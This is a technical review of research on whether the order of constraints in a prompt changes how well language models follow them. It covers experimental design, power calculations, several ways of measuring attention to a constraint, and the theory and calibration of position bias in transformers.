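Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced IFScale in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*. It asks a model to write a business report that includes every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. They tested 20 models and divided the error rate in the last third of each list by the error rate in the first third. A ratio above 1 means models did better on earlier words. The ratio was close to 1 for short lists, peaked at around 150 to 200 words, and then fell, mostly to between 1.0 and 1.5 beyond 300 words.

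These ratios are hard to compare with Zeng and colleagues' percentage points. An increase in errors from 1% to 2% gives a ratio of 2, while an increase from 40% to 60% gives 1.5. The findings on short lists are more relevant to the bicycle prompt, and they show little effect. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) likewise found no consistent relationship across models between position and compliance in lists of up to ten instructions.

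*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 4,000 prompts with up to 20 constraints in shuffled order and found that the effect of a constraint's position differed between models. Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to follow earlier constraints more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on later ones.

However, the position score used by Purpura and colleagues mixes the effect of position with the effect of list length. The score for the first slot uses lists of every length, while the score for the twentieth uses only lists of 20, and nearly all the models did worse on lists of more than 15. Suppose a model satisfies 90% of constraints in lists of ten and 70% in lists of 20, regardless of slot, and that half of the lists have each length. The first slot would score 80% and the twentieth 70%, even though position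 had no effect. This could explain some of the early advantage they report. It can't explain the late advantage, which runs in the opposite direction, so the difference between model families may well be real.

### Newer models

Zeng and colleagues tested models that are now old, and more recent single-turn results suggest smaller effects. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on shuffled lists of up to 12 constraints. Within each list length, the correlation between position and compliance averaged 0.029 in absolute value, and it was positive for some lengths and negative for others.

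A correlation of 0.029 could still mean a difference of about 4 percentage points in compliance between the first slot and the last, assuming individual pass-or-fail results, seven slots and 50% compliance overall. Vasileva also pooled the models, so an early advantage in one could cancel a late advantage in another. The same can happen between constraint types. If models follow language constraints more often when they come early and length constraints more often when they come late, the average may show no effect, although choosing the right order for a particular prompt would still help.

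*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested how the position of a single instruction affected compliance. The instruction told Claude Sonnet 4.6, working as a coding agent, to begin every new or modified function with a particular comment. McMillan placed it at five points in a 250-line configuration file and ran 50 sessions for each. Compliance was 67.7% at the top, 61.8% at the bottom and 63% to 64% in between, and the overall test found no significant effect of position.

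McMillan estimates a difference of 5.9 points between top and bottom, with a margin of error of 6 points on either side, so the interval runs from about 0 to 12 points. McMillan's argument that the results rule out effects above about 6 points therefore seems to be mistaken. An effect as large as the one Zeng and colleagues found in a single turn would fit inside the interval.

Some newer models follow simple instructions so reliably that constraint order can hardly affect their compliance. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a 2026 re-run of IFScale by a company that sells monitoring tools, reports perfect scores from current frontier models with 500 required words. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the required words in most tests with up to 5,000. But in Vasileva's tests, which include constraints on sentence structure and word count, the same model satisfied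 all the constraints at once less than half the time once there were seven. Researchers can still study order in strong models by choosing constraints that these models sometimes break.

Zeng and colleagues found by far the largest effect when they added constraints over several turns. None of these 2026 tests repeats that experiment, so it is unclear whether that effect persists in current models.

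### Designing a better order experiment

A better experiment would put each constraint in each slot. For the bicycle prompt, the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B do this, but A comes directly before B in two of them and never directly after it. A difference between slots could then come partly from a constraint's neighbours. Using all six orders solves this problem. Testing all 5,040 orders of seven constraints would take many runs, but seven well-chosen orders can put each constraint in each slot, and 14 can also put every constraint directly after every other one equally often.

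Comparing A-B-C with C-B-A keeps the comma rule (B) in the middle, so if compliance with it changes, the cause is probably the surrounding constraints rather than its position. A and C should have similar lengths, or B will still move by a few tokens. This comparison is needed to understand results like the jump in format compliance over several turns.

Researchers should keep the tasks, constraints and wording the same in each order, so that they can compare different orders of the same prompt. Compliance often varies more between tasks than between orders. In McMillan's experiment, it ranged from 45% on one coding task to 84% on another, but differed by 6 points between the top and bottom of the file. A harmless rewording of each prompt can again serve as the baseline.

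The analysis has to account for correlation between checks on the same response. Vasileva found that a response with the wrong number of sentences tends to fail every constraint that depends on that number. The average correlation between failures was 0.067. With seven constraints per response, the standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + 6 × 0.067, or about 1.4. This means 14,000 checks give about as much information as 10,000 independent ones.

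Resampling by prompt deals with this. The researcher draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the orders and constraints for each prompt together, and recalculates the difference in compliance. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives an interval for the order effect. If many prompts share a task, the researcher should resample whole tasks. Zeng and colleagues used each of their 200 tasks in 120 prompts, so their 24,000 prompts contain less independent evidence than 24,000 prompts with separate tasks would.

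The number of prompts needed depends on the size of the effect and on how often the two orders give different results. Suppose a model obeys the French constraint in 60% of prompts under A-B-C and 55% under C-B-A. In 15% of prompts it obeys only under A-B-C, in 10% only under C-B-A, and in the rest the order makes no difference. Score each prompt +1, −1 or 0 accordingly. The mean is 0.05 and the variance is 0.25 − 0.05² = 0.2475. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, the required number of prompts is

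$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.2475}{0.05^2} \approx 776$$

Using separate prompts for the two orders would take about 1,530 prompts per order, so pairing halves the number of responses. Detecting a 10-point difference would take only about 190 paired prompts if compliance still differed between the two orders on a quarter of them. These figures assume independent prompts and apply to one constraint, so measuring the effect separately for language, length and format would take this many prompts for each.

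Experiments that intervene on attention also need enough prompts to measure the effect precisely. In the earlier example, the question was whether swapping attention weights closed 15 points of a 20-point gap or only 5. If the swap changes the result in a quarter of prompts, estimating its effect to within 5 points takes about 370 prompts, which is just enough to distinguish a 15-point effect from a 5-point one.

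## Choosing a measure of attention to a constraint

A model with 1,000 heads that writes a 200-token answer computes 200,000 rows of attention weights. To compare how much attention the French constraint receives in two orders, a researcher has to reduce these rows to a few numbers. Researchers can do this in several ways, and the choice can change which of two constraints appears to receive more attention.

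### Mass and mean weight per token

The simplest measure is attention mass. For one head, one answer position *i* and a constraint whose tokens form the set *C*, the mass and the mean weight per token are

$$\text{mass}_i(C) = \sum_{j \in C} a_{ij}, \qquad \text{mean}_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_{ij}$$

Mass and mean both take almost no computation once the weights are available. Mass favours long constraints. A head that spreads its weight evenly over a 100-token prompt puts 0.20 of it on a 20-token constraint and 0.05 on a 5-token one. The mean removes this advantage but is lower for wordier constraints. If a head attends only to "French", changing "Write in French" to "Please write the whole description in French" lowers the mean even if the weight on "French" stays the same.

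In a prompt with longer constraints, suppose A has 20 tokens and a mass of 0.30, while B has 5 tokens and a mass of 0.20. Mass ranks A first, but the mean per token ranks B first, with 0.040 for B and 0.015 for A. Both rankings are correct, because mass measures how much of the head's weighted sum comes from the constraint, while the mean measures how strongly the constraint's typical token stands out.

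The choice matters less for order effects than this example suggests. A constraint has the same tokens in both orders, so its mass and mean always rise or fall together, by the same percentage. The two measures can lead to different conclusions when a researcher compares different constraints, or positions that hold different constraints.

### Adding the size of the value vectors

A large weight on a small value contributes little to a head's output. To take this into account, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output as

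$$h_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O$$

and measured the length of each term, ‖*a* *f*(*x*)‖, in place of the weight alone. This needs some extra matrix multiplication but no further pass through the model.

They tested the measure on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separator token received large weights but had short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for that token and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Common words also had shorter vectors, while attention weight was almost unrelated to how common a word was. Weights alone may therefore overstate the contribution of words like "the" and "in", which most constraints contain.

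Adding value lengths can reverse the toy ranking again, in either direction:

| Measure | A (20 tokens) | B (5 tokens) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | 0.30 | 0.20 | A |
| Mean weight per token | 0.015 | 0.040 | B |
| Mean weight × length, if lengths are 3 for A and 1 for B | 0.045 | 0.040 | A |
| Mass × length, if lengths are 1 for A and 2 for B | 0.30 | 0.40 | B |

A threefold difference in average length is large compared with the variation in a typical BERT head, where the standard deviation of vector lengths was 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, however, the longest vector was 13 times the length of the shortest.

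Kobayashi and colleagues also used both measures to match German words with their English translations inside a translation model. They picked the source word with the largest weight or scaled weight and compared the matches with reference alignments. In the best layer, scaling reduced the error rate from 29.8% to 25.0%. The choice of layer affected the error rate far more than scaling did.

The main weakness of the scaled measure is that it ignores direction. Two vectors of length 2 that point in opposite directions cancel, but their lengths add up to 4. For a constraint of several tokens, adding the vectors before taking the length is safer. Even then, a long vector may push the output towards something unrelated to the constraint.

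### Tracing attention back through the layers

All the measures so far describe a single layer, so they miss information that reaches the answer indirectly, as when the demand for French travels through "Bonne route". Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing such indirect routes. Both begin by mixing each layer's attention matrix *W*, averaged over its heads, with the identity matrix *I*, to represent what the residual stream carries forward at the same position:

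$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the first layer up to the layer of interest. The result is a sum over every path from an answer position to an input token, where each path's value is the product of the weights on its links. Attention flow treats the links as pipes with limited capacity and finds the largest total flow between the answer position and the input token.

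Suppose an answer token attends to "route" with weight 0.4 in layer 2, and "route" attended to "French" with weight 0.5 in layer 1. Halving these weights gives links of 0.20 and 0.25. Rollout multiplies the links, so this path contributes 0.05 to the total. Flow is limited only by the smaller link, so it can send up to 0.20 along the path.

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They then compared each measure with the effect of blanking out one word at a time in 2,000 sentences. In the final layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. They also tested a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, but compared the measures with gradients instead. The advantage of rollout and flow nearly disappeared, with correlations of 0.09 for raw attention,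 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Rollout's estimated computation grows with the square of the number of tokens, while flow's grows with the fourth power, so doubling the prompt multiplies flow's computation by 16. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its comparisons for this reason. Both methods leave out the value vectors and the feed-forward parts, and their equal split between attention and the residual stream is an assumption.

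Both methods also have a more serious problem in decoders, which Abnar and Zuidema warned about. Their model had no causal mask. With a mask, both methods favour early tokens because more positions can attend to them. In an example with three tokens and two layers, where every position divides its attention equally among the tokens it can see, rollout from the third token gives 0.32 to the first token and 0.24 to the second, although the third token's attention weights for both are equal in each layer.

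In the bicycle prompt, rollout would therefore tend to give a higher score to whichever constraint comes first (A in A-B-C, C in C-B-A), and a researcher could mistake this for a finding about the model. Rollout scores need a correction for position before researchers can use them to study constraint order.

### Removing the constraint, or estimating the effect

A researcher can also skip the weights and ask what happens to the answer without the constraint. Given a prompt and the response that the model wrote, the importance of a constraint is

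$$\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt without } C)$$

Bastings and Filippova note that scoring every token separately takes one forward pass per token plus one for the full prompt. Scoring three whole constraints takes four passes. But deleting a constraint shifts every token after it, which is a problem in a study of position. Blocking all attention to the constraint's tokens instead leaves the other tokens where they were.

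Gradients need less compute, since one forward and one backward pass give a score for every token. Bastings and Filippova distinguish two kinds of gradient score. The length of the gradient measures sensitivity, or how much the output would respond to a change in the token's vector. Multiplying the gradient by the vector estimates saliency, or how much the token contributed. Suppose the output is 5*x* + *y*, with *x* = 0.1 and *y* = 2. The output is five times as sensitive to *x* as to *y*, but *x* contributes 0.5 and *y* contributes 2.

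Gradients can also be close to zero when the model is nearly certain. If the French constraint makes a French opening 99.9% likely, a small change to the word "French" may hardly affect that probability. The constraint would then look unimportant even though the model follows it reliably. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging gradients over a series of steps from a blank input to the real one, but they require a backward pass for each step.

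### What Zeng and colleagues measured

After finding that hard-first orders improved compliance, Zeng and colleagues tried to explain why. They describe the results in terms of the model's attention, but their measure is a gradient-based importance score and does not use attention weights. For an instruction token *x* and a response token *y*, they define importance as the change in the probability of *y* when *x* is removed:

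$$I(x,y) = p(y \mid Z) - p(y \mid Z \text{ without } x)$$

Here *Z* is all the text before *y*. To save computation, they replace this difference with the gradient of the model's output for *y* with respect to the vector of *x*. They then scale each score by the largest one for the same response token, add up the scores within a constraint, and average over the *N* tokens of the response:

$$S(x,y) = \frac{10 \cdot I(x,y)}{\max_k I(k,y)}, \qquad \text{importance}(C) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y}\sum_{x \in C} S(x,y)$$

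Zeng and colleagues applied this measure to Llama-3-8B, using 200 randomly chosen prompts for each of three kinds of order: hard-first, easy-first and a mixed order with an index of −0.05. Importance was similar at every position in the mixed order but rose and fell in steps along the prompt in the other two. Constraints received the most total importance in hard-first orders, and they take this to explain why those orders work better.

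Zeng and colleagues also compared types of constraint and found that importance was highest in hard-first orders for every type except content constraints and constraints on the start or end of the response. Compliance with these two types fell in single-turn prompts, and the researchers conclude that compliance is strongly correlated with attention.

The evidence for this is thin. It consists of 24 averages from a single model, one for each of eight groups in three orders, and Zeng and colleagues report no correlation coefficient. They ran no interventions, so even a perfect correlation would not show that importance drives compliance. The match is also not quite exact. Compliance with length constraints was 30.3% in the mixed order and 30.0% in the hard-first order, although a gap this small could easily be noise.

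Position could produce the same pattern, because hard-first orders move content and start-or-end constraints to the back, where they might score lower on importance and, for unrelated reasons, fail more often.

The formula also divides by the largest score for any token, so a word's scaled score can change when its raw importance does not. Suppose "French" has a raw importance of 0.02 in both orders, but the largest score is 0.04 in A-B-C and 0.10 in C-B-A. The scaled scores for "French" are then 5 and 2. Zeng and colleagues say that the factor of 10 helps to filter noise, but in the formula as printed it multiplies every score equally, so it cannot change any comparison.

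Summing over tokens also favours long constraints, and descriptions in their data range from one short sentence to three. In hard-first and easy-first orders, each position tends to hold particular types of constraint, so differences in wording could look like differences between positions. A mixed order would even these out, which may be why the steps appear only in the two sorted orders.

The most serious difficulty is that the score depends on the response the model wrote. Suppose the model complies and opens with "Ce", which has a probability of 0.70 with the French constraint and 0.02 without it, so the constraint's importance is 0.68. If the model instead fails and opens with "This", which has a probability of 0.60 with the constraint and 0.90 without it, the importance is −0.30. The constraint scores high in the first case partly because the model obeyed it, so some correlation between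 importance and compliance is built into the measure. The gradient version may not match these numbers closely, but it also depends on what the model wrote.

A better test would score the same French reference answer under both orders, so that any difference in importance would come from the prompt. It should also use the same tasks and constraints in each order, which random sampling does not guarantee, and include prompts spread over several turns, where hard-first orders helped content constraints and start-or-end constraints the most. The pattern Zeng and colleagues describe fits only the single-turn results.

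### Choosing heads, layers and generation steps

A researcher who uses attention weights still has to decide which ones to include. The usual default is to average over all heads, which can hide large changes in a few of them. Suppose five heads out of 1,024 carry the French constraint to the answer, and the attention mass each places on that constraint rises from 0.10 to 0.50 when the order changes. Those increases raise the average over all heads by only about 0.002, which small shifts in the other 1,019 could easily mask.

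Useful heads seem to be rare. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scored heads in six models by how much more they push the output towards a correct answer using the relevant passage than using the rest of the text. In every model, a few heads scored high and the vast majority scored close to zero. Disabling the top heads severely damaged retrieval but left the models' stored knowledge intact, while disabling up to 50 of the lowest-scoring heads affected neither. The top heads find facts in a text, and different heads may handle constraints.

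Taking the maximum over heads has the opposite problem, because among 1,000 heads at least one will probably give heavy weight to almost any constraint. A better method is to select heads by how much disabling them reduces compliance, then compare their attention across constraint orders on new prompts.

Layers differ just as much. In Kobayashi and colleagues' translation model, the scaled measure had an error rate of 25.0% in the best layer and an average of 60.4% across layers. There is no standard choice of layers for measuring attention to constraints. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026), for example, uses only the last four for its constraint-attention score. The last layers are close to the output, but their vectors also mix in the most information from other positions.

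Analysts can also easily pick the wrong row of weights. A decoder predicts each word at the position of the word before it, so the weights used to predict the first word of the answer are in the row for the prompt's last token. In the translation model, early layers tended to match the word just entered, and later layers tended to match the next word. With plain weights, the best error rate was 29.8% when Kobayashi and colleagues assigned each row to the word just entered, and 47.7% when they assigned it to the next word.

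Most constraints matter at only a few steps. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) gives an example where one constraint asks for a postscript. In a 330-token response, the effect of leaving out that constraint peaked on "Post" and "script", with scores of −6.65 and +8.96. These two scores partly cancel, and together they add only 0.007 to the average over the whole response.

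The right steps to measure depend on the constraint. For French, the first word of the answer is probably the most informative, because after that the French text itself shows which language to continue in. For the comma rule, a researcher could look at the steps where the model gives a comma a probability of, say, at least 5%. In both cases, the researcher should choose the steps before making the comparison.

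### Learning which heads to count

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, let the data choose the heads. Their method, AT2, gives each head in each layer a coefficient θ and scores a piece of text *C* by

$$\text{score}(C) = \sum_{\text{layers } \ell}\ \sum_{\text{heads } h} \theta_{\ell h} \cdot \text{mass}_{\ell h}(C)$$

where the mass is an average over the tokens of the response. To learn the coefficients, they repeatedly blocked attention to a random half or so of the tokens under study and recorded how likely the model still was to produce its original response. They then adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted these changes as well as possible. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring a new response requires no removals.

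They tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, using up to 400 examples from each of several datasets. One test measured how much less likely the response became after removing the five highest-scoring pieces of text. The other measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals. AT2 consistently outperformed plain averaging and gradients, and came close to methods that perform many removals for each new response. Averaging did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini, where the largest coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers rather than spread more evenly as in the other two models.

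Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied much the same idea to regions of an image, using mean attention in place of mass. These are their averages over five kinds of task for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on the same two tests:

| Method | Rank correlation | Drop without the top five regions | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
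| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| Learned head coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Random scores reach 0.31, probably because any set of positive scores predicts that the response becomes less likely as more regions are removed. Average attention is only 0.09 better than random scores, while the learned combination is 0.41 better. Both use the same attention weights, so the weights contain information about influence that averaging loses.

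These results are encouraging, but they concern images and passages of text, and the same coefficients may not work for constraints. AT2 also predicts the effect on the response the model wrote, so it has the same difficulty with broken constraints as Zeng and colleagues' score. Kang and colleagues trained only on examples with correct final answers, which would be a poor choice for studying failures. To study constraint order, a researcher would need to train on several orders, include responses that break constraints, and check that the predictions are equally accurate in each order.

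Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. The score adds up separate contributions, so it misses interactions between tokens, such as two constraints that matter only in combination. Attention also helps determine the whole distribution over possible next words. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably uses tokens relevant to both, whichever word it then produces.

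### Getting access to the weights

Fast implementations of attention, such as FlashAttention, compute the weights without storing the full matrix. For a model with 1,024 heads and a text of 2,000 tokens, storing the weights for every head would take about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Researchers can switch to a slower implementation, or save the residual stream vectors and recompute only the rows and columns they need. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recomputed the weights they needed for AT2, which still ran more than twice as fast as a single forward pass.

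Researchers usually can't access the attention weights, value vectors or gradients of closed models. They can still remove a constraint and measure how often the model satisfies it anyway. If the provider reports probabilities, they can also measure how removing the constraint changes the probability of a fixed answer. Comparing these results across orders can show whether the constraint has less influence in one order than in another, but not whether attention is responsible.

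## Separating position from content in attention scores

In the bicycle prompt, the French constraint might have an attention mass of 0.14 in the first slot and 0.08 in the second just because any text in the first slot receives more attention. Before interpreting the difference, a researcher needs to know how much of a difference other text would show between the same two slots.

### Sinks and distance

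An attention sink can take up most of a head's weight, leaving less for the constraints. Suppose the first token of the prompt takes 60% of a head's weight in one constraint order and 20% in the other, and the French constraint gets a quarter of the remainder each time. The French constraint then gets 10% of the total weight in the first order and 20% in the second, although its share of the non-sink weight is the same.

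Sinks form because of a token's position. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, trained small attention networks on data in which no position was more informative than any other, and a sink still formed on the first token. When they changed the mask so that every token could attend to a short prefix, sinks formed on all the prefix tokens. Earlier work they cite found the same patterns in large models, and also found that replacing the softmax with a function that can output exact zeros weakens sinks.

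Most chat prompts begin with a special marker, so the attention sink usually falls outside the constraints. A researcher can exclude the first token and rescale the other weights to sum to 1. If a prompt begins with a constraint instead, the sink may fall on that constraint and make it look far more important than it is.

Positional encoding makes attention scores depend on distance. Some models use ALiBi, which subtracts from each score an amount proportional to distance before the softmax. With a slope of 0.1 per token, moving a constraint ten tokens further away divides its unnormalised weight (the exponential of its score) by about 2.7. In rotary encoding, distance has less effect on the slowest pairs of numbers, which turn by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. Over 1,000 tokens they turn by 0.1 radians, and the cosine is still 0.995. The slow pairs therefore hardly distinguish between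 the slots of a short prompt, though the fast ones can.

### Dilution

The length of the context matters too. Suppose a constraint has ten tokens, each with five times the unnormalised weight of any other token. Its mass among 100 tokens and among 1,000 tokens is

$$\frac{10 \times 5}{10 \times 5 + 90} = 0.36, \qquad \frac{10 \times 5}{10 \times 5 + 990} = 0.048$$

The attention mass on the constraint has fallen from 36% to under 5%, although the constraint has not changed. A constraint token still gets five times the weight of an ordinary token, so reporting this ratio with the mass helps distinguish dilution from a weaker match.

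Dilution can still matter, because the constraint's value vectors now make up a much smaller part of the head's weighted sum. The size of the effect depends on the other tokens' value vectors.

Reordering the constraints from A-B-C to C-B-A doesn't change the prompt's length, so dilution should barely affect that comparison at the start of the answer. Dilution is a much bigger problem when the user gives constraints over several turns, because each constraint then has a different amount of text after it.

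### How early tokens gain influence over many layers

The causal mask gives early tokens an advantage that no single layer's heat map shows. If we trace the influences on a token backwards through the layers, the trace can only stay where it is or move to an earlier token at each layer. The first token can attend only to itself, so a trace that reaches it stays there.

Wu and colleagues turned this into a theorem about a simplified network with one head per layer and no residual connections or feed-forward parts. They assumed that the query and key matrices stay below a fixed size in every layer, and that the product of the value matrices does not grow without limit as layers are added. Every attention weight that the mask permits is then at least some small positive number ε. After *t* further layers, the share of token *i*'s context that comes from token *j* satisfies

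$$P_t(i,j) \le C\,\big(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\big)^t \quad \text{for } j > 1$$

where *C* is a constant below 1. The bound shrinks towards zero for every token except the first, so in the limit all of the context comes from the first token, whatever the text. A mask that restricts each token to a window of recent text only slows this down.

Wu and colleagues then added positional encoding that favours nearby text. With an ALiBi-style slope *m*, a token at distance *x* has a cumulative influence proportional, up to constant factors, to

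$$\binom{t+x}{x} e^{-mx}$$

The first factor counts the routes through the layers, and the second is the penalty for distance. Their product peaks near *x* = *t*/(*e*ᵐ − 1). With *m* = 0.8, the value in their experiments, the peak is about 8 tokens back when *t* is 10 and about 24 when *t* is 30. Influence shifts towards earlier text as depth increases and towards recent text as the slope steepens. They derive a similar trade-off for rotary encoding.

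In the experiments, small networks had to find the matching item among eight and give its label. Deeper networks were more biased towards early items, even when the training data were unbiased. But performance dipped in the middle only when the training data were biased towards both the first and last positions, which suggests that training data also shape position bias in real models.

### What residual connections change

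Large models have dozens of layers, and their influence does not all end up on the first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace the mismatch to the missing residual connections. They describe each layer as the same kind of mixture that Abnar and Zuidema used for rollout:

$$R_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A_t$$

where *A* holds the attention-based transfers between tokens and λ is their relative strength. Rollout fixes λ at one half, but Herasimchyk and colleagues estimate it separately for each layer from the sizes of the vectors in a forward pass.

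The effect is easy to see with three tokens that divide their attention equally among the tokens they can see. After ten layers, the influences on the third token are as follows:

| Strength of attention (λ) | From the first token | From the second | From the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.905 | 0.078 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0.304 | 0.194 | 0.502 |

With weak attention, the ends have more influence than the middle, although no token's content plays any part.

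Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that in networks of finite depth, the causal mask shifts influence towards early tokens, while stronger residual connections and positional encodings that favour recent tokens shift it towards late ones. They assume that later tokens distribute their attention further to the right than earlier tokens do. This holds almost exactly for the averaged attention patterns they measured, but may not hold for an individual head on an individual prompt.

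The two theories differ most on very deep networks. In Wu and colleagues' model, influence always collapses onto the first token. Under similar bounds on the matrices, Herasimchyk and colleagues show that the outcome depends on the sum of λ over all layers. If the sum grows without limit, influence still collapses, so residual connections alone are not enough to prevent it. With λ fixed at 0.1, the first token in the example would hold 99% of the influence after 100 layers. If the sum stays finite, as it does when λ shrinks with depth as 1/*t*², later tokens keep some influence however many layers there are. Real models have a limited number of layers, so neither limit describes them directly.

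Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their predictions with gradient-based influence in ten models on three collections of text. They measured error as the average distance that the predicted influence would have to move to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the prompt's length. The error was 0.62 with attention alone, 0.60 with λ fixed at one half, and 0.09 with the estimated values of λ. For the ALiBi models, they had removed all content information from the attention scores, so the close match suggests that much of the average influence profile comes from the architecture. The evidence is less clear for rotary models, because their attention patterns came from real text.

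This is strong evidence about average influence but not about compliance. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave open how their influence profiles relate to task performance.

### Lost in the middle

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured task performance directly in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models a question and a set of passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied where that passage appeared. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when the right passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. Without any passages it scored 56.1%, slightly better than when the right passage came tenth.

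The curve differed between models even then. Claude-1.3 stayed between 56% and 60% at all the positions tested, and the smallest Llama-2 model did better with late passages but not with early ones. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with text near the end, and often did better with information in the middle than at the start. *Can Calibration of Positional Encodings Enhance Long Context Utilization?* (Zehle and Aßenmacher, 2026) still finds both the dip in the middle and the bias towards text near the end in modern models. Because the curve varies so much, researchers cannot use a published one to correct attention scores and have to measure the effect of position in the model and prompts they are studying.

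### Calibrating attention by position

In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of the dip in attention. They measured the average attention per token that Vicuna-7B, a 2023 chat model, gave each of 20 documents just before answering. The first and last documents received the most attention, even after the researchers shuffled them. Content also mattered, since the tenth document received more attention when it contained the answer.

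They proposed a simple model of these scores:

$$\text{attention}(\text{document}, k) = \text{relevance}(\text{document}) + \text{bias}(k) + \text{noise}$$

where *k* is the document's position. If this is right, the difference in attention between two documents should be the same wherever both of them stand. The differences at one position had a rank correlation of 0.76 with those at another, so the model is a fair approximation.

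To estimate the position bias, Hsieh and colleagues measured how much attention the same dummy document received in each position. They subtracted this from the attention the real document received there, then ranked 20 documents by their scores, with the answer in the middle document. That document ranked in the top three for 20.5% of questions with raw attention and 68.3% with calibrated attention, compared with 15% expected by chance. Raw attention therefore contained much information about relevance, but position bias obscured almost all of it.

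The subtraction assumes that position adds a fixed amount to the weight. If position instead adds a fixed amount to the score before the softmax, it multiplies the weight. Suppose moving from one slot to another halves every weight, so that neutral text falls from 0.02 to 0.01 and a constraint from 0.08 to 0.04. Subtraction gives 0.06 and then 0.03, which looks like a drop in attention to the constraint's content, but the ratio to neutral text is 4 in both slots. Hsieh and colleagues also fitted a multiplicative model and got a correlation of 0.75, so their data do not favour either version. It is safest to calculate both the difference and the ratio, and to distrust any conclusion that depends on which one is used.

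Hsieh and colleagues also intervened, redistributing attention among the documents according to calibrated relevance in the last 16 of Vicuna's 32 layers. These are the percentages of correct answers on one of their two datasets, with 20 documents:

| Position of the answer | Original attention | Calibrated attention |
|---|---|---|
| First | 71.9 | 66.4 |
| Tenth | 47.3 | 56.2 |
| Last | 50.7 | 51.8 |

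The gap between the first and tenth positions shrank from 24.6 points to 10.2, which is the kind of evidence needed to show that attention accounts for part of a layout effect. But more than a third of the reduction came from worse performance in the first position. The method also concentrates attention on documents with high relevance scores, which could help the middle position even without any correction for bias. Redistributing attention just as sharply using uncalibrated scores would show how much the correction contributes.

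### Position inside the vectors

Correcting the attention weights in one layer may leave positional information in the vectors used to compute them. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, tested this by having Mistral-7B retrieve one value from each list of 50 random key-value pairs.

The researchers changed the causal mask in layers 2 to 8 so that the tokens of the target pair could not attend to anything before the pair. They then measured attention in layers 15 to 20, where the mask and positional encoding were unchanged. Attention to the target and accuracy both rose at every position in the list. For targets in the middle, attention rose almost to the level for targets at the start. The effect of the mask change must have reached the later layers through the residual stream.

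Yu and colleagues conclude that the residual stream carries positional information created by the mask. That is plausible, but the altered mask also stopped the target's vectors from mixing with those of other pairs, which might make the target easier to find regardless of position. Similarly, if the French constraint receives more attention in the first slot, this may be because of its position or because its vectors contain nothing from the other constraints.

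A second experiment bears more directly on position. Yu and colleagues found single entries of the residual stream whose average value rises or falls steadily along the text. They scaled one such entry only for the attention of the prompt's last token in the middle layers. This raised average accuracy by up to 9.3 points on questions about documents and up to 15.2 points on key-value retrieval. Results varied between models, and LLaMA-2 13B's retrieval accuracy fell from 71.0% to 53.9%. They chose which entry to scale using retrieval examples, so the gains on that task are less surprising. They note that newer models such as Qwen2.5 are already nearly perfect at retrieval, which leaves little for the method to improve.

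*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) goes further and changes both the mask and the positional encoding. The method lets documents attend to each other in both directions and assigns their positions according to the attention between them instead of their order in the prompt. The output then provably does not depend on document order. Treating constraints A, B and C the same way would eliminate the order effect by construction, but it would not show whether the effect had come from attention between the constraints or from attention to them while the model was answering.

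### Instruction drift over a conversation

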